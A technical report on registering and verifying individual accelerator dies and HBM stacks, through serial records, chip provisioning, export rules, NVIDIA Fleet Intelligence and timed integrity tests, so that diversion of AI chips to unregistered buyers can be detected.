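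Memory matters much more to someone estimating how many unregistered accelerators could exist. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula's best guess for all Chinese makers was 7 million, enough for about 600,000 accelerators if 70% of packages work. (They write "dies", but the arithmetic requires stacks.) The forecasts are far apart, but in both cases domestic memory would limit production. On Grunewald and Akula's assumptions, 100,000 recovered stacks would yield

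$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.7}{8} = 8{,}750$$

additional accelerators.

The memory makers' sales records are the best place to track those stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of HBM wafers, by Grunewald and Akula's count. If each of them recorded the buyer of every serial number, an investigator who obtained an unregistered accelerator could read the numbers off its stacks and find out who had bought them. This would work with HBM already in production, provided that the stacks still function and their numbers are genuine, but it would reveal a diversion only after it had happened.

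A packaging house can complete the record by noting which serial numbers go into which package. That is 8,000 numbers for 1,000 B300s. The GPU could also read the numbers at start-up and sign them along with its firmware measurements, so the owner couldn't falsify the list on the host. Neither step needs new circuits in the memory.

Requiring authentication at boot is a bigger change, and its value depends on which part does the checking. A GPU that authenticates its stacks can detect counterfeit or substituted memory, but a stolen stack would still work in someone else's accelerator. To prevent that, the stack has to authenticate the processor and work only if the check succeeds.

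Even such a lock could fail in the decoy scheme. If a stack accepts whichever processor key the packager enters at assembly, the company that designed the decoy could put the same key in both the decoy and Huawei's accelerator. To prevent this, the memory maker would have to decide which processor designs its stacks accept and check a certificate for each device. Samsung would in effect be licensing its customers' chips, which those customers may not welcome.

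| Method | What it reveals or prevents | New hardware | Effect on repair | Effect on second sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record serials at sale and assembly | traces a recovered stack to its buyer | none | update the record if the packager replaces a stack | small; each supplier shares its records |
| GPU signs the serials at boot | also shows a changed stack in a registered package, unless it copies the old number | none, but new firmware | update the expected list | small, if all suppliers fill in the register |
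| GPU authenticates each stack | reveals a substitute even if it copies the old number | a key in every HBM base die | a failed key can disable a package | every supplier must support the same protocol |
| Stack authenticates the GPU | prevents use in an unapproved accelerator | a key checker and a lock in every HBM base die | a failed lock disables a stack, and perhaps the package | every supplier must also agree on which processors to accept |

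Repair is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because nobody routinely replaces an HBM stack in a finished package. Cadence notes that a memory fault can already make the whole chip useless. The added losses come from false alarms. If the authentication block failed in one stack in 1,000, about 0.8% of eight-stack packages would contain a failed block, and a strict boot check would make them all scrap.

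Second sourcing is the stronger objection. Accelerator makers want to buy from all three suppliers, and the B300 that TechInsights examined shows that NVIDIA now uses Micron as well as the two Korean companies. The suppliers make their HBM base dies in different processes and with different foundries, so each would have to build and test its own security block. If one supplier lacked the block, NVIDIA would have to stop buying from it or let its GPUs accept unauthenticated stacks. Accepting them would keep production going, but anyone substituting memory could then use that supplier's stacks. A common protocol in a future JEDEC standard would remove much of this difficulty. Until one exists, it seems worth recording serial numbers but not requiring authentication.

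## Issue, register and re-check the identity

A manifest lists whichever dies were in the package when the maker signed it. Its reliability depends on what happened to those dies between the wafer and the final test, and on whether anyone updates the list afterwards.

### From the wafer to the data centre

The table follows a package with two compute dies, A and B, as in Blackwell. Makers divide the work differently, so the third column gives the usual arrangement.

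| Stage | Identity that can exist | Who has the equipment | What could be diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | a number in fuses or a PUF fingerprint for each die | the foundry or a test house | whole wafers, or good dies recorded as bad |
| Dicing | the same | the foundry or the packaging house | loose dies |
| Assembly | a list of the dies in each package | the packaging house | good dies recorded as lost in assembly |
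| Final test | a key and certificate for each die, and a signed manifest | the packaging house, with the maker's signing equipment | working packages recorded as failures |
| Board | a board serial number linked to the package | the server manufacturer | complete packages, with their keys |
| Data centre | fresh signed answers | the owner | complete machines |

If the maker issues keys only at final test, anything in the first three rows can disappear before it has a key, as the Sophgo dies did. Issuing keys at wafer test would close that gap, but the maker would waste certificates on dies that later fail, and a certificate written before assembly can't identify the neighbouring die. It seems better to give each die an identifier at wafer test and issue its certificate at final test.

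### OpenTitan's two stages

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip, works this way, and its documents are unusually complete. It is a single die, but a compute die with its own root of trust could go through the same steps. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* divides the work into Chip Probe, which takes place on the wafer, and Final Test, which takes place after packaging:

1. A new die starts in a raw state, in which it can do nothing except enter test mode. The tester opens test mode with a secret token that is the same for every die.
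2. The tester checks the circuits and records the die's unique Device ID. It also writes three secrets into the die: a 256-bit wafer authentication secret and two 128-bit tokens, one for reopening test mode and one for leaving it permanently.
3. The tester can then lock the die for its journey to the packaging house.
4. After packaging, a second tester unlocks the die, configures it and moves it into its production state, which closes the debugging ports.
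5. The die prepares the contents of its certificate and signs them with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret.
6. A provisioning appliance, a server on the factory floor that keeps the maker's signing key in a tamper-resistant module, checks that signature and signs the certificate. A copy goes to an online register.

Step 5 connects the two stages. A die that never went through wafer test has no authentication secret and can't get a certificate. The maker also has a list of every die that passed on the wafer. If 10,000 dies passed and 9,300 have certificates, the maker can ask for each of the other 700 individually, which is harder to evade than a request for a count of scrapped dies.

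OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a locked die as no more capable than a raw one, but that die is only a security chip. An accelerator maker would have to connect the lock to the arithmetic circuits, or a stolen compute die might work while its security block stayed locked. The token for leaving the raw state is also the same for every die, so anyone who obtained a leaked copy could unlock every wafer stolen before testing.

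OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* doesn't trust the foundry or the packaging house to keep the die's secrets, but it assumes that the two won't collude. A register that has to withstand attack by a state can't rely on that assumption. If staff at wafer test copied a die's authentication secret and staff at the packaging house misused it, they might obtain a valid certificate for a key held in some other device, and the die itself could then be diverted.

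A second open design, Caliptra, is a root of trust that makers build into larger chips. Its die also requests a certificate, and a protected signing module approves the request. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lets the maker choose when to do this but, for simplicity, describes every step as taking place at final test. A maker who followed that timing literally would have no named dies before final test.

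A two-die package needs an extra step that neither design includes. After both dies have certificates and have passed a test at full speed, the maker signs the manifest that joins them.

### Naming a die before it has a key

The early name can be a number. OpenTitan's Device ID has 256 bits, half of them for the die's origin. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, that half has 16 bits for the maker, 16 for the product, 64 for the individual die and 32 for a checksum. The 64 bits can encode the wafer lot and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Anyone can read the number, so it is only a label, but the die later uses it as one of the inputs to its identity key, so a different number would produce a different key.

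A PUF can identify a die before anyone has written a fuse. The most common kind uses ordinary on-chip memory. Each memory cell has two nearly identical halves, and tiny manufacturing differences between them determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1 when the power comes on. Most cells start with the same value every time, so the pattern identifies the die. *Chiplet Security*, a vendor page from Synopsys, puts the memory needed at 0.2 kilobytes and presents the method as a way to track chiplets that have no permanent storage.

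That is about 1,600 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of them flip between two readings of the same die. The two readings would then differ in about 160 places, while readings from two unrelated dies would differ in about 800. If the bits are independent, the standard deviations are 12 and 20 places respectively, so a limit of 400 is 20 standard deviations from each average. Real memory cells don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the margin leaves plenty of room for error. Fingerprints for 2 million dies would take up 400 megabytes.

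Fingerprints would be most useful after a diversion. TechInsights could match the dies in Huawei's accelerators to a design, whereas a fingerprint could match each die to a wafer and an order, if an investigator could still read the memory as it started up. But a fingerprint that leaves the die is only a label, so to prove its identity the die has to keep the pattern inside, derive a private key from it and obtain a certificate for the matching public key.

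### Who signs the certificates

The appliance that signs certificates has to be near the production line, so some makers give each factory its own issuing key. NVIDIA documents this for the TPM in a switch tray, the part of a rack that connects its GPUs. The table compares that certificate hierarchy with the one Gu and colleagues captured from an H100.

| Level | Switch tray's TPM | H100 |
|---|---|---|
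| 1 | NVIDIA Identity Root | Root |
| 2 | TPM Identity authority, kept at headquarters | Model |
| 3 | Provisioning Facility authority | Provisioner |
| 4 | the TPM's own attestation key | Device Identity |
| 5 | none | Attestation |

At level 3, NVIDIA has separate issuing authorities for its manufacturing facilities, and they certify the TPMs directly. The H100's Provisioner key has the same role and a similar name, but no public document ties it to a factory. The Provisioner certificate comes with the driver, not from the GPU, so if every factory had its own, each driver would need to contain all of them. That would be feasible for a few factories but awkward for many, which is a small reason to doubt that each factory has its own key.

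If each factory had its own issuing authority, a part's certificate would show where the maker provisioned it, so the register wouldn't have to rely on the packager for that information. Separate authorities would also limit the damage from a corrupt factory, because the maker could revoke that factory's authority. However, every legitimate package from the same line would then need a new certificate.

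### The registry record

The basic unit of the register should be the die, since a die exists before its package does and may outlast its usefulness. A package entry then points to its dies. An invented entry for a two-die accelerator might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Package | PK-004217 |
| Sold as | two active dies, 160 streaming multiprocessors, 288 GB |
| Position A | wafer 7F31-12, column 4, row 9; public key 4c1e; active |
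| Position B | wafer 7F31-19, column 2, row 6; public key 9b07; active |
| Memory | eight stack serial numbers |
| Assembly | site 3, 14 August 2026 |
| Manifest | version 1, signed by the maker |
| Board and holder | board 88-1093; named data centre |
| Status | in service |
| Last correct answer | 4 December 2026 |

If the second die has no key, the maker would enter that die's serial number or fingerprint instead and mark the die as unproven. The register should keep every old entry when a new one is added, since an investigator will want to know where a die was before it went missing.

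| Event | What changes in the register | What happens to the keys |
|---|---|---|
| A die fails wafer test | the die becomes scrap and never joins a package | the maker issues none |
| A package fails final test | the package and both dies become scrap | the maker revokes any certificates |
| A customer returns a package | the maker becomes the holder | they survive only if engineers don't open debugging access |
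| A refurbisher moves a package to another board | the board and perhaps the holder | nothing |
| Someone replaces a die | the old package entry closes, and a new one refers to it | the maker signs a new manifest |
| The maker sells the package with die B disabled | B becomes "disabled", and "sold as" lists the smaller product | the maker disables B's key or records that it should never answer |
| A package stops answering | the status becomes "silent", with a date | nothing until someone inspects it |

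**Scrap.** When one die in a finished package fails, the working die beside it is scrapped too, even though it is still worth stealing. OpenTitan has a scrap state that permanently disables the chip but leaves one port working so an inspector can read its state. CHIPS Alliance's guide goes further and has Caliptra erase its fused secrets. Neither measure would stop an accelerator's arithmetic circuits unless the maker had connected them to the same control. Until makers do that, an inspector needs to see scrapped packages destroyed.

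Revocation is a weaker remedy because an accelerator computes just as well with a revoked certificate. NVIDIA's attestation results can already report a certificate as revoked, but this matters only if someone checks them, so revocation doesn't stop an accelerator in a hidden data centre from being used.

**Returns.** Engineers who diagnose a failure may need debugging access that a chip in service must refuse. OpenTitan provides this access through a return state, which requires a token unique to the die. Entering the state erases the owner's data and can't be undone. The state is also an input to the key derivation, so a die in the return state can't reproduce the identity it had in service. This protects the register, because nobody can use the return state to debug a registered die and still have it answer with its registered identity. However, any package diagnosed this way would become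 scrap, which is harder to accept for an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars than for a cheap security chip. A maker would probably run ordinary tests first and open debugging access only on packages it had already given up on.

**Refurbishment.** Most refurbishment replaces fans, power components or the board and leaves the package sealed. The keys stay the same, so a register based on them needs only a new board number.

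**Disabled dies.** A package sold with one working die is the hardest case to check, because it looks like a package from which someone has kept a good die. The packager may have put a dead die in place of die B and say that B failed in assembly. If the wafer-test record shows that the B listed for that package passed, the register can use its key or fingerprint to confirm that the same die is there. The maker should also disable B with a fuse. If only firmware disables it, altered firmware might re-enable it, so the register should count both dies as active.

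### What the foundry rule requires

US export rules already make foundries and packaging firms keep some of these records. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 was partly a response to the kind of diversion that a die-level register would address. Foundries had previously been told to treat chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer could avoid this check by ordering a die just under the transistor limit and hiring a packaging firm to build it into a product that exceeded the performance threshold.

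A foundry can rebut the rule's presumption partly through what happens in packaging. Approved packaging firms and designers are publicly listed. The Bureau chose measures that somebody can verify. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packaging firm can help confirm the transistor count. Design files are less useful because contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse them and performance is hard to judge from a design. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) adds that the rule introduced new reporting requirements and a form for vetting customers.

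The rule is still in force, though its details keep changing. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. The Bureau expected the extension to add 20 approved designers. The November rule on remote access then reduced the routes open to designers in some places.

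None of this identifies a particular die, since a foundry can comply fully while knowing only that an approved firm packaged some dies of a certain size. But the rule gives the foundry and the packager a reason to exchange facts about each product, and they could include a list of Device IDs with the transistor count. Approved firms would have only a little more to report, and unapproved firms would be the obvious ones to investigate.

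### What Fleet Intelligence checks

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the largest identity check now in use for packages in service. NVIDIA described it as opt-in in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States to use it came almost a year later. The tool's records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

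The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each host computer. It collects two kinds of data:

- **Attestation evidence:** the agent obtains the GPU's signed measurements, and NVIDIA's servers return a pass or a fail, once a day or on demand.
- **Telemetry:** the agent reports temperature, power, utilization, memory bandwidth, errors and the like. NVIDIA describes a signature only for the attestation evidence, so a verifier has to assume that the owner of the host could alter the rest.

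NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence also refers only to GPUs, not to individual dies. The sample output for NVIDIA's attestation tool has one set of claims per device, with labels such as "GPU-0" and "GPU-1". Each label refers to a whole package, so Fleet Intelligence has the same coverage as a Blackwell's ordinary attestation.

The tool attests only Blackwell and newer GPUs and, according to NVIDIA's installation guide, only on systems outside confidential-computing mode. Hopper GPUs send only telemetry. The tool therefore can't attest the H100, where one key covers all the compute, but can attest Blackwell, where one key may cover half. In an audit of H100s, the agent's data are roughly as trustworthy as the host.

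The location check is too coarse to help with dies. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Moving a die to another building in the same city would fall well within that margin.

NVIDIA's engineers know of an unsolved general problem, which is how to bind separate components so that nobody can relay answers or substitute parts. Nertney and Gilson (2026) list it among the challenges they have encountered, in the abstract for a June 2026 talk. They were discussing racks of GPUs, CPUs and switches, so this isn't evidence either way about the two dies in a package.

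### Timing the whole package

A performance check is more useful if the verifier pairs each attestation with a timed test that only a full package can finish in time. Based on NVIDIA's figures for the B300, two tests would complement each other.

The arithmetic test is a fixed amount of matrix multiplication, generated from the verifier's random seed. 150 quadrillion four-bit operations take 10 seconds on an intact package at its rated 15 petaFLOPS, and 20 seconds on a single die. Real programs run below the rated speed, so the verifier would first measure the normal time on a trusted B300.

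The memory test fills most of the 288 gigabytes, say 270, and reads through it repeatedly, with each pass depending on the result of the last. One pass takes

$$\frac{270\ \text{GB}}{8{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 34\ \text{milliseconds},$$

so 100 passes take 3.4 seconds. A package with one die has only 144 gigabytes of its own and must fetch the other 126 from elsewhere on every pass. Even over a 900-gigabyte-a-second link to a neighbouring GPU, that takes 140 milliseconds a pass, or 14 seconds in all. The data must be slow to regenerate from the seed, or the package could recompute the missing part instead of storing it. The verifier should also test every GPU in the server at once, so that no neighbour has memory to lend.

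| Condition of the package | Arithmetic test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 s | 3.4 s |
| B missing or dead | 20 s | 14 s or more |
| B replaced by a good die of the same model | 10 s | 3.4 s |
| B replaced by a die at 60% of normal speed | 12.5 s | about 3.4 s |
| Intact, but hot or short of power and running at 80% | 12.5 s | about 3.4 s |

Both tests catch a missing or dead die, but a good substitute passes both. A mediocre substitute looks like an overheated original, so if the verifier sets the limit tight enough to catch mediocre substitutes, it will also keep flagging overheated originals.

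Other false alarms would come from another program running on the GPU, a failing memory stack, a power cap set by the operator, or a legitimate partition into smaller instances. The register's "sold as" field would prevent false alarms for products with one die disabled. If one healthy GPU in 1,000 failed the test on a given day, testing 100,000 GPUs daily, roughly the number in Fleet Intelligence, would produce 100 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures on different days before sending an inspector would remove most of them, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a broken fan.

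Testing a GPU for ten seconds a day takes up about 0.01% of its time. The interruption matters more, because a large training run may stop on thousands of GPUs while one of them is tested. Operators would therefore want to run the tests between jobs.

The weak point is still that the owner's host could pass the work to another machine, and nobody would notice a fraction of a second's delay in a 10-second test. A verifier can partially tie the test to the signature by using the digest of the test result as the nonce for the attestation. (A SHA-256 digest is exactly as long as an SPDM nonce.) This proves that somebody had finished the work before the GPU signed, but it doesn't prove that the GPU did the work. For that, the GPU's own firmware would have to run the test and sign the result $r$ with the elapsed time $\tau$ by its own clock:

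$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key},\; n \,\|\, m \,\|\, r \,\|\, \tau).$$

This would probably need new firmware but no new silicon, and NVIDIA has announced nothing of the kind.

An inspector on site can manage without it by connecting the server to a trusted host computer, cutting its other network links and running the tests there. Martin reports that NVIDIA will keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are still where they should be. Adding a minute of timed tests to such a visit would show whether each package still computes like two dies, which can't be learned from reading the labels.
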